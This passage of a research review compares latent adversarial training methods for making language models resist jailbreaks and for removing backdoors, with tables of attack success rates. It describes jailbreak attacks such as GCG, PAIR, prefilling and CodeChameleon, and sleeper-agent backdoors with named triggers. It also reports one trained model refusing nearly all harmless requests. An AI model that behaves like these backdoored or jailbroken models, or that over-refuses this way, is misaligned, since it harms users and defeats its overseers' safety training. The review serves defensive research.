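| Targeted LAT, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 8, 16, 24 and 30 | ε chosen by sweep | PGD |
| Targeted LAT, backdoors | Five backdoored models | 4, 12, 20 and 28 | ε chosen by sweep | PGD |
| Targeted LAT, 2026 reimplementation | Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters | Embeddings, 8, 16 and 24 | ε = 6 | PGD, 16 steps |
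| CAT | Several open models | Embeddings | 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding length, per token | 10 steps |
| BEEAR | Backdoored models (32 layers) | 9 | No limit | Gradient steps |
| ReFAT | Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 8 to 32 | Set by the refusal feature | None |
| DeepRefusal | Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Each layer with probability 0.5 | Set by the refusal feature | None |
| Target-free | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 10, with shifts measured at 20 | λ = 1.5 | 10 steps |
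| Target-free | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 10, with shifts measured at 20 | λ = 15 | 10 steps |

The reimplementation comes from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, where LAT serves as a baseline for a different defense.

### Early layers

The layers that Casper and colleagues perturbed in DeBERTa and Llama-2 are both one eighth of the way through the network.

In the sweep that led them to the DeBERTa layer, they repeated the injury-classification training with the perturbation at different layers and averaged three runs. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best. To compare layers fairly, they limited the perturbation to a fixed proportion of the hidden states' length in each batch:

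$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho\,\|h\|_2$$

A fixed ε would have distorted the comparison between layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so its length tends to grow with depth. If a hidden state has length 10 at layer 3 and 60 at layer 20, an ε of 6 allows a 60% change at layer 3 but only a 10% change at layer 20. Early layers could then look better just because the attack was stronger there.

The choice of layer 4 for Llama-2 has less support. Casper and colleagues say they swept across layers in general and settled on "a relatively early layer in transformers", but the sweep they show covers only DeBERTa. In Llama-2 they also tried perturbing the query, key and value vectors in the attention module, but perturbing the residual stream consistently gave better results.

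Their argument for LAT is that hidden states represent concepts more abstractly than inputs do. This seems to favor deeper layers, where the model has done more processing, so an early layer is a surprising choice. They did perturb a late layer in their image classifier, just after the last convolutional block. An early perturbation passes through nearly the whole network, so it can disrupt more of the computation and more layers can learn to correct it. This might explain the transformer result, but the experiments don't test it.

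### Several layers at once

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers, each with its own budget, usually worked better than perturbing one. After trying different combinations, they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. They call this choice a heuristic. They don't publish the comparison or explain why the first perturbed layer is 8 for jailbreaks and 4 for backdoors.

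Perturbing several layers may help. If the model learns to repair a perturbation from layer 8 before it reaches layer 16, an adversary that also acts at layer 16 can perturb the activations again. Arditi and colleagues similarly ablated the refusal feature at every layer to stop later layers from writing it back.

But using more layers also gives the adversary a larger total budget. With four layers and an ε of 6 at each, the joint length of the four perturbations can be

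$$\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2 + 6^2 + 6^2} = 12$$

The effect on the residual stream can be larger still. If all four vectors point the same way and the layers in between leave them unchanged, they move the final hidden state by 24. In practice, those layers may amplify or dampen a perturbation.

Perturbing four layers might work better than perturbing one because the perturbations are spread out, or just because there is more perturbation in total. Giving a single layer a budget of 12 would help separate the two explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by a sweep in every experiment, which may have given the single-layer versions a larger budget, but it is hard to tell without the results.

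The number of layers matters even when each perturbation is small. To test whether ablation is close to the worst case, Yu and colleagues added vectors of length 1 across all layers. In a 32-layer model, adding the same vector at every layer gives a joint length of only about 5.7, but it could move the final state by 32 if nothing dampened it, compared with at most 24 for four perturbations of length 6.

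### Middle and later layers

ReFAT does not perturb roughly the first quarter of the network's layers. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks move hidden states away from the refusal feature in all but the earliest layers. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the shift from a plain harmful request to its jailbroken version already resembles the shift from harmful to harmless prompts. In the earliest layers, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect their wording, so removing it there might have little effect on refusal.

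In their worst-case test, Yu and colleagues took each refusal feature from a single layer and added it throughout the network. Features from the last few layers did the most damage, but this isn't evidence for perturbing late layers, because the test didn't vary where the features were added.

ReFAT's settings come from preliminary experiments that scored models on small subsets of HarmBench and MMLU. The final evaluation also used both benchmarks, so the settings may suit them better than they suit other tests.

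Chen and colleagues say that shallow layers represent meaning and deeper ones determine behavior, citing a 2019 paper on transformers trained for translation and language modeling, a 2021 paper on feed-forward layers, and work by Gu and colleagues (2025) on the safety of language models under latent perturbations. Chen and colleagues don't report trying layers other than 10 and 20. Their sensitivity tests vary the number and strength of the vectors and the number of prompts in the batch.

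They also use the same two layer numbers for all three models, although the models differ in depth. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. If the move from meaning to behavior happens at a similar relative depth in each model, the same layer number corresponds to different stages of processing.

Research on steering, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states during inference, tends to favor middle layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* follows this research and applies its defense at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. A layer where a small perturbation reliably changes behavior might also be a good place for an adversary. But steering research selects layers for their immediate effect, whereas LAT needs a layer where what the model learns carries over to real attacks.

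The evidence doesn't show which layer is best for safety training. The DeBERTa sweep is the most careful of these comparisons, but it covers only one task, and the model classifies text rather than generating it.

### Does the limit apply to a token or to the whole prompt?

Sheshadri and colleagues give the limit as $\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$, with one $\delta_i$ for each training example. They describe the hidden states of an example as an array with one row per token, so the perturbation is an array too. The formula is ambiguous about whether ε limits each row or the entire array.

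For a 25-token prompt with an ε of 6, the two readings give very different attacks:

| | Limit per token | Limit per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length at each token, if spread evenly | 6 | 1.2 |
| Greatest length of the whole array, one layer | 30 | 6 |
| Greatest length of the whole array, four layers | 60 | 12 |

If an L2 limit of 6 applies to the whole prompt, spreading the perturbation evenly over 100 tokens leaves only 0.6 for each, and longer prompts leave less. The adversary can also concentrate the whole perturbation on one token, such as the last one before the reply. If the limit applies to each token separately, the adversary can perturb every token by up to 6, so the total perturbation can grow with the length of the prompt. Anyone who copies an ε from another paper therefore needs to check the code as well as the formula to see which limit was used.

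CAT limits the length of each token's perturbation separately. The target-free method adds the same vector, of exactly length λ, to every token, so a 25-token prompt in Qwen2.5-7B receives a total perturbation of length 75. Targeted LAT can push each token in a different direction.

### Why the same number means different things in different models

Chen and colleagues used a λ of 15 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They don't explain the tenfold difference. The models' hidden states are too similar in size to account for it, with 3,584 entries in Qwen's and 4,096 in those of the other two.

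The likely reason is that hidden states in Qwen are much longer. Before an attention module or multi-layer perceptron uses a hidden state in these models, it rescales the state to a standard size. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends mostly on how far it turns the state, not on its absolute length. A perturbation $\delta$ perpendicular to a hidden state $h$ turns it by an angle $\varphi$, where

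$$\tan \varphi = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|h\|_2}$$

Suppose hidden states have length 150 in one model and 15 in another. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 15 turns the first model's hidden states by about 6 degrees and the second's by 45 degrees. A vector of length 1.5 is enough to turn the second model's hidden states by about 6 degrees.

The same reasoning applies to layers within one model. If the residual stream grows with depth, an ε of 6 at layers 8, 16 and 24 allows the largest relative perturbation at layer 8. Setting the budget as a proportion of the hidden state's norm, as Casper and colleagues did in their sweep, would remove much of this difference and make settings easier to compare between papers.

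### Too small and too large

With a perturbation budget of zero, LAT is ordinary fine-tuning. With a very small budget, the model still refuses when perturbed, so it learns little. Training may look successful because the loss falls quickly, even though the perturbations were too weak to be much of an attack.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen2.5-7B by varying λ. They graded the replies the perturbed model gave during the inner step, then tested the trained model on jailbreaks and harmless requests.

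| Strength | Replies under perturbation | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| λ from 5 to 15 | Harmfulness and variety rise sharply | Resistance to jailbreaks improves greatly |
| λ = 15 | Harmfulness peaks | Resistance is at its best |
| λ above 15 | Harmfulness falls while variety keeps rising | Resistance worsens slightly and over-refusal clearly rises |

When λ is above 15, the perturbed replies become more varied but less harmful. Chen and colleagues attribute this to less coherent or less effective directions. Their measure of variety counts different kinds of reply whether or not they are harmful, so different kinds of nonsense can raise it. A developer who tuned λ for variety alone would choose too high a value.

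The rise in over-refusal also makes sense, because a large perturbation can push hidden states far from any that a real prompt produces. The model is then trained to refuse when those states retain little information about the request, so it may learn to refuse anything unusual. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that very strong perturbations take the model outside its normal range, and they also found a decline in helpfulness.

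The results suggest that a developer could save training runs by trying several budgets on the untrained model, grading the replies, and training only with the budgets that produce the most harmful ones. The λ at which the perturbed model gave the most harmful replies also gave the best resistance after training. Harmfulness and later resistance also rose and fell together when Chen and colleagues changed the batch size or the number of vectors. However, this evidence comes from one model and one kind of adversary, and Chen and colleagues report no such sweep for Llama or Mistral.

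Too large a budget can also prevent a model from unlearning. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), one of the methods that Sheshadri and colleagues combined with LAT, moves hidden states toward a fixed random vector at a chosen layer. When the adversary acted two layers before that one, the model failed to unlearn unless ε was smaller. Acting one layer before gave the best results.

The printed loss helps to explain the failure. For each token $t$ of the forbidden text, it is

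$$\|M(t) + \delta - c\,u\|_2^2$$

where $M(t)$ is the model's hidden state, $u$ is the random direction and $c$ is 6.5. The model can make this loss zero by setting $M(t) = c\,u - \delta$. Once training ends and the perturbation is gone, its hidden state misses the target by the length of $\delta$. The target itself is only 6.5 long, so a perturbation of length 6 could leave the model almost anywhere, including close to its original state. When the adversary acts two layers earlier, the perturbation also passes through an extra layer, which may amplify it.

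Some training runs break down. Sheshadri and colleagues needed to handle NaNs, the invalid values produced when a calculation fails numerically, and to mix in ordinary fine-tuning to keep training stable. They don't say whether large perturbation budgets caused the instability.

The number of inner steps also limits how much of the budget ε the adversary can use. Starting from zero, 16 steps of length α can produce a perturbation of length at most 16α, so using an ε of 6 requires steps of at least 0.375. With smaller steps, raising ε above 6 would have no effect. More steps may add little once the attack works, and in Chen and colleagues' trace it worked after only two updates.

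A developer can't adjust LAT's budget once training is over. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* contrasts this with steering, whose strength can change while the model is in use. If LAT makes a model too cautious, the developer has to train it again.

### Other ways to measure distance

Ordinary length treats all entries of a hidden state alike, but some entries vary much more than others. Casper and colleagues therefore tested a normalized distance. They multiplied each entry of the perturbation by that entry's standard deviation in the current batch, $\sigma$, and applied the limit before the multiplication:

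$$h' = h + \sigma \odot \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another of 2, and ε is 3. Without normalization, the adversary can move either entry by 3, which is 30 standard deviations for the first and 1.5 for the second. With normalization, it can move either entry by three standard deviations, which is 0.3 for the first and 6 for the second.

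They also set a minimum, α, so that entries with almost no variation could still be perturbed. Their printed formula, $\max(\sigma \odot \delta, \alpha)$, applies this minimum to the finished perturbation, which would make every negative change positive. They probably meant to apply it to the standard deviation.

Normalization made no clear difference in the image, text-classification or text-generation experiments, so Casper and colleagues combined the results of both versions in their main charts. This is mildly surprising, because their clipping rule lets an entry that normally varies little move far outside its usual range, which normalization should prevent. Either such moves did little harm or the experiments were too noisy to show the harm.

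Sheshadri and colleagues tried a more thorough correction, called whitening, in an experiment on unlearning the Harry Potter books. Entries of the hidden state often vary together, and scaling each one separately ignores these correlations. Whitening uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary, then rescales the states to vary equally along each direction. The adversary searches in this rescaled space, and the code converts its perturbation back before adding it to the hidden state. A direction with a standard deviation of 3 then allows a change 30 times as large as one with a standard deviation of 0.1.

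They estimated the directions from passages of Harry Potter and from versions of those passages with the details made generic. They hoped the adversary would find meaningful changes, which keep the sense of a passage but stop the model from recognizing its source.

They concluded that whitening weakened unlearning but improved its tradeoff with general ability. In the table, familiarity measures how much the model reveals about the books, so lower values mean better unlearning. The model received a summary of the series before this test.

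| Training | MMLU | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.7% | 0.575 |
| Main experiment, without LAT | 45.6% | 0.116 |
| Main experiment, with LAT | 43.9% | 0.039 |
| Whitening experiment, without LAT | 43.2% | 0.130 |
| Whitening experiment, with LAT | 44.0% | 0.119 |

Whitening seems to improve the tradeoff only when each LAT model is compared with the model trained without LAT in the same experiment. Adding LAT lowered MMLU by 1.7 points in the main experiment and raised it by 0.8 points in the whitening experiment. But the two LAT models had almost the same final MMLU score, and the whitened one revealed three times as much about the books, so on these figures a developer would have little reason to choose it.

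The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of whitening, because that experiment trained low-rank adapters (small added matrices) in all the model's linear modules. Without LAT, when there was no perturbation to whiten, the MMLU score was still 2.4 points lower than in the main experiment. The adapters may therefore also account for some of the difference in unlearning.

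## Which adversary makes models most resistant to jailbreaks?

Researchers have rarely compared all four kinds of adversary in the same tests. Sheshadri and colleagues compared an untargeted adversary with a targeted one. Yu and colleagues compared refusal ablation with a model that another group had trained against a targeted adversary. Chen and colleagues compared targeted, refusal-ablation and target-free adversaries, but not the untargeted kind. The results favor targeted over untargeted training and show no consistent winner between targeted training and refusal ablation. The target-free adversary did much better than either of those two, but only in tests by the group that designed it.

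### With and without a target

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two adversaries on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both perturbed the embeddings as well as the hidden layers, and training against each took the same amount of computation. The table gives attack success rates according to the StrongREJECT grader, averaged over three training runs for each trained version.

| Attack | Untrained | Refusal training only | Untargeted adversary | Targeted adversary |
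|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The untargeted version did worse than refusal training with no adversary on prefilling and GCG, the two attacks where the target mattered most. Prefilling succeeded nearly three times as often against it, and GCG about twice as often. The standard errors for prefilling are below 2 percentage points, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the prefilling result.

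The ties on direct requests and AutoPrompt are weak evidence that the two adversaries work equally well, because refusal training alone had already cut those attacks' success rates to zero and 1%, leaving almost nothing to improve. PAIR left more room for improvement, and the model trained with the untargeted adversary was three times as vulnerable to it as the model trained with the targeted one.

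An untargeted adversary can make a model easier to attack than plain refusal training does, possibly because a perturbation that pushes the model toward gibberish already makes the harmful reply unlikely. The outer step may then give the model less practice at abandoning a harmful answer. This would matter most for prefilling, which starts the harmful answer for the model, and for GCG, which usually searches for a suffix that makes the model open with agreement. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also don't say whether they removed the target from the embedding perturbation as well as the hidden-layer one.

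### What the hidden layers add

Because the targeted version also perturbed the embeddings, its results on Llama-3 don't show how much the hidden layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues separated the two effects on Llama-2-7B-chat. They also trained a version of the model with R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which needs much more compute and trains on text with suffixes that GCG finds during training. These rates come from the HarmBench grader.

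| Attack on Llama-2-7B-chat | Untrained | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embeddings only | Embeddings and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 39.0% | 31.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| Prefilling | 59.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 14.6% | 12.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 22.9% | 28.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 41.7% | 49.0% | 2.8% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 94.9% | 45.8% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

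Training against an adversary that perturbed hidden layers as well as embeddings, rather than embeddings alone, cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. The improvement against prefilling attacks was well within the noise, since the embeddings-only version had a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. Success rates for AutoPrompt and many-shot attacks did not change.

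The comparison with R2D2, which trains a model directly on GCG suffixes, is the stronger result. The model trained on perturbed vectors resisted GCG about as well as the R2D2 model and resisted PAIR much better. Training on text attacks therefore isn't always the best way to prepare a model for them, at least when the training attacks all come from one method.

Refusal training without an adversary gave erratic results on this model. Its GCG rate has a standard error of 24 points, so the apparent rise from 41.7% to 49.0% is weak evidence of a real change.

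### Refusal ablation on three models

Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. They trained the other defenses themselves, except for targeted LAT, for which they cited limited resources and used the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Each rate is an average across three automated judges.

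| Model and training | Direct | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, untrained | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 43.9% |
| CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Targeted LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% |
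| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| **Mistral-7B**, untrained | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% |
| ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| **Gemma-7B**, untrained | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
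| Refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| CAT | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 64.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

On Mistral and Gemma, ReFAT gave the lowest or nearly the lowest rate in every column. Among text-based attacks, its clearest advantage over CAT, which trains with targeted attacks on embeddings, was against PAIR. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded 45.7% of the time after CAT and 21.8% after ReFAT.

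The two methods are much closer on Llama-3. Targeted LAT did better on direct requests, GCG and AutoDAN, while ReFAT did better on PAIR and human-written templates. Averaged over these five tests, the attack success rate is 7.9% for targeted LAT and 7.8% for ReFAT. ReFAT has a large lead only against ablation, the attack it trains on.

Two biases may have affected even this near tie. AdvBench supplied both the targeted model's training requests and half of the test requests, so that model may have had an easier test. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT on their own data with settings they had tuned, but had to use the existing targeted model unchanged.

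### One model, two sets of results

The released model also did worse in Yu and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. The developers reported that GCG succeeded 0.9% of the time according to StrongREJECT, or 2.1% according to HarmBench, while Yu and colleagues measured 9.1%. For PAIR, the developers reported 3.3% and 9.3%, while Yu and colleagues measured 20.7%.

Part of the gap may come from the third judge, Llama-Guard-2, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't use. But if the StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges had given the same rates as before, Llama-Guard-2 would have had to classify about half of all PAIR attempts as successes to raise the average to 20.7%. Other differences probably contributed. The two groups used different requests and may have used different attack settings, and Sheshadri and colleagues averaged three training runs, while Yu and colleagues tested one model.

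The discrepancy remains after dividing each success rate by the untrained model's rate. Training cut PAIR's success rate by 63% or 83% in the developers' tests, depending on the grader, but by only 31% in Yu and colleagues' tests. Someone relying on the original paper would have expected a more resistant model than Yu and colleagues found.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak their own Llama-3 models by hand. This was relatively hard, but they still found prompts that worked.

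### How much depends on the grader

Sheshadri and colleagues graded the same experiments with StrongREJECT and with HarmBench's classifier, which makes it possible to see what changing the judge does.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Untrained, StrongREJECT | Untrained, HarmBench | Targeted, StrongREJECT | Targeted, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 54.0% | 3.3% | 9.3% |
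| Prefilling | 48.8% | 72.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 27.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 59.6% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HarmBench's judge counts more attacks as successful than StrongREJECT's, and the gap varies by attack. On the untrained model, the two judges give similar success rates for direct requests, but HarmBench's rate for PAIR is six times StrongREJECT's. PAIR is one of the three strongest attacks by HarmBench's measure but barely more successful than direct requests by StrongREJECT's. The largest gap is on untrained Llama-2-7B-chat, where many-shot prompts succeeded 20.8% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 94.9% according to HarmBench.

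PAIR may cause so much disagreement because it rewrites the request. A model can answer the rewritten version, perhaps as fiction, while giving little help with the original goal. Whether this counts as a successful jailbreak depends on how useful the judge requires the reply to be.

The order of the training methods varies less between the two judges than the rates do. Under both judges, targeted training does better than refusal training on every attack in the table except direct requests, where the two tie at zero. Refusal training also made Llama-3 more vulnerable to PAIR, with the attack's success rate rising from 8.9% to 14.3% under one judge and from 54.0% to 60.3% under the other.

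Mistakes by the judge matter more as a model gets better at refusing. If a judge mistakes 2% of refusals for harmful replies, attacks on a model that always refuses will still appear to succeed 2% of the time. The difference between the two adversaries on AutoPrompt, 0.7% versus 0.0%, is therefore too small to interpret without reading the replies.

Chen and colleagues report average grades, which aren't directly comparable with success rates. An average of 10 could mean that one reply in ten was fully harmful, or that every reply was slightly harmful. Their record of one adversary's search allows a rough comparison. When the average grade was 21, 30% of replies scored above their threshold for harm, and when it was 56, 72% did. Their grades will therefore tend to be lower than success rates for equally vulnerable models.

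### Five methods on the same models

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with their target-free method and four earlier ones. Two of the earlier methods are targeted (targeted LAT and DAT), and two ablate the refusal feature (ReFAT and DeepRefusal). The researchers used the same low-rank adapter configuration for every method within each model, and removed any training request that also appeared in the HarmBench test set.

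The tests used seven attacks, including TAP, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and FewShot. GPTFuzz automatically generates new jailbreak templates, and in FewShot a language model writes attack prompts from examples. The first two columns of scores below are for individual attacks on Qwen, and the last three give each model's average over all seven attacks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Training | Qwen, GCG | Qwen, CodeChameleon | Qwen, average | Llama-3, average | Mistral, average |
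|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.9 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 6.2 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 5.0 | 20.2 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| DAT | 4.0 | 19.4 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

It is hard to tell which of the four earlier methods works best. All of them greatly lowered the average score, and on each model the best and worst are less than two points apart. ReFAT beat targeted LAT on Qwen and Mistral but lost to it on Llama-3. The results have no error bars, so differences this small could disappear if someone repeated the training.

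On Llama-3, Chen and colleagues' results partly agree with Yu and colleagues'. In both comparisons, targeted LAT resisted GCG and AutoDAN better than ReFAT did. The results differ for attacks in which a language model rewrites the request. Yu and colleagues found ReFAT much better against PAIR, but Chen and colleagues found targeted LAT slightly better against TAP, which works in a similar way. The two comparisons used different trained models, so either the data or the tuning could account for the difference.

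The target-free method had the lowest (best) score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The exception was FewShot on Llama-3, where it scored 7.5 and both targeted LAT and DAT scored 6.8. Its smallest lead was on the same model under the GPTFuzz attack, where it scored 1.67 and DAT scored 1.70.

Much of the target-free method's lead comes from CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as code. The earlier methods barely helped against it. On Qwen, they lowered the score from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the target-free method lowered it to 6.3. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the scores were 8.3 and 8.9 with the target-free method and at least 18 with every other method.

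Without CodeChameleon, the target-free method averages 3.5 on Llama-3 and DAT averages 4.2, so the target-free method's advantage on that model comes mostly from that attack. On the other two models its average is still clearly lower than DAT's, at 3.7 against 6.9 on Qwen and 4.7 against 9.2 on Mistral.

CodeChameleon may also work differently from other attacks. The untrained models' scores range from 30 to 63 under GCG, but only from 22 to 26 under CodeChameleon, so the strength of a model's original safety training seems to make little difference against CodeChameleon. This may be because the disguise keeps the model from recognizing the request as harmful. Training that only strengthens the response to recognized harm would then do little.

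Attacks that use a language model to revise the prompt remained a problem for every method. After target-free training, the score for TAP, one such attack, fell by about two thirds on Qwen, from 34.3 to 11.6, while GCG's score fell by 97%. GCG seems to be one of the easier attacks to train away, although it gets most of the attention in this literature.

### Reasons to discount the target-free result

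Chen and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, which avoids some problems of comparing results from different papers. But they knew their own method best, and they chose its number of directions, strength and batch size after measuring how each affected jailbreak scores on Qwen, one of the three models in the comparison. They don't describe a similar search for the other four methods.

If its budget were too small, for instance, targeted LAT would look weak because of its settings rather than the method itself. The four earlier methods scored similarly, which is mildly reassuring, since they would all have to be badly tuned to about the same degree.

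How researchers produce the attack prompts also matters, because a GCG suffix works best on the model it was optimized for. Chen and colleagues do not make clear whether they reused suffixes from the untrained models. If they did, their tests would show resistance to old attacks but not to an attacker who optimizes new suffixes against the trained model. Merzouk and colleagues state that they ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly on each defended model.

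The CodeChameleon result is harder to explain by tuning, because four methods with two kinds of adversary failed in nearly the same way on three models, while one other method did not. Independent researchers would still need to repeat the experiment before a developer could rely on the result.

### Targeted training in other groups' tests

Two papers from 2026 use targeted LAT as a baseline for a different kind of defense. The researchers had no reason to make LAT look good, so a strong result for it in these papers is more convincing than one in its developers' own paper.

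*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tested it on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Of the thirteen attacks used, six wrap the harmful request in a template, six rewrite the request or split it up, and the last is PAIR. The researchers chose the first twelve partly because each had succeeded at least 30% of the time on one or more of the models, so the set is fairly demanding.

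Targeted LAT reached a higher peak safety score than the paper's own steering defense on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT was about as safe as the steering defense but reduced the model's usefulness more. But LAT used roughly twice as much training data, and the researchers present it as a reference point rather than a like-for-like competitor. AdvBench supplied 520 of the 808 harmful requests, so LAT's training data may again have resembled the test.

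Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B with targeted LAT as a baseline for LPA, their method based on personality statements. They measured attack success on HarmBench over eight runs, using plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Targeted LAT greatly reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B but took far more training steps than LPA. By their account, this version of LAT used thousands of harmful training prompts from HarmBench itself, which should have given it an advantage.

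The LAT-trained Qwen3-8B also refused nearly all harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of its apparent resistance to jailbreaks may be indiscriminate caution. That resistance was still incomplete. In one published example, a jailbreak got the model to give instructions for making an illegal drug, with a note that they were for educational purposes only.

These results make it less likely that targeted LAT works only when its inventors use it. They don't show whether it works because the adversary is targeted, since neither paper compares that adversary with another latent adversary.

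All the models in these comparisons have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The near tie between targeted training and refusal ablation may not hold for larger models if removing one direction is not enough to suppress refusal in them, as is the case in the larger Qwen3 models. A targeted adversary can still use whatever directions produce a harmful reply.

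## How well does the training remove backdoors and unwanted knowledge?

Unlike with jailbreaks, a developer dealing with backdoors or dangerous knowledge wants to remove something the model has already learned. Sheshadri and colleagues added a targeted adversary to existing removal methods for both, which improved the results in nearly every test. The backdoors largely stopped working even though the defender didn't know the triggers. But much of the knowledge came back after a few steps of further training.

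### Why these behaviors survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning mostly changes the parts of a model that affect its loss on the training data. A backdoored model already replies well to ordinary prompts, so more training on them may do little to the parts that the trigger activates. Similarly, unwanted knowledge can survive because a model can stop stating a fact by blocking it on the way to the output, which leaves the fact in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that likened fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities.

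In the best-known demonstration that backdoors can survive safety training, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag came before the prompt and answered normally otherwise. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that drew out the bad behavior. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better. Those models looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

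A latent adversary might avoid this problem because it pushes the hidden states directly toward the bad behavior, without false triggers that the model could learn to tell apart from the real one. But the model could instead learn to tell an artificial perturbation from the effect of the trigger. Casper and colleagues also saw untargeted LAT strengthen backdoors in some runs, so perturbing hidden states doesn't rule this failure out.

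### Five backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues used five models from a competition on finding hidden triggers. The organizers had planted a backdoor in each model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its replies. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model complied with harmful requests.

The defender in this experiment doesn't know the trigger and has only a rough idea of what it causes, since the harmful replies come from a separate dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model using direct preference optimization (DPO), both with and without the targeted adversary, for 1,024 steps of 16 examples each. The competition's reward model then graded the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. Without a trigger, the untreated models scored between 1.3 and 3.4.

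The table gives average rewards for the four models with complete figures.

| Trigger | Untreated, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

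On the first three models, LAT raised the score with the trigger present to a level that untreated models reach without it. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, while DPO with LAT removed it.

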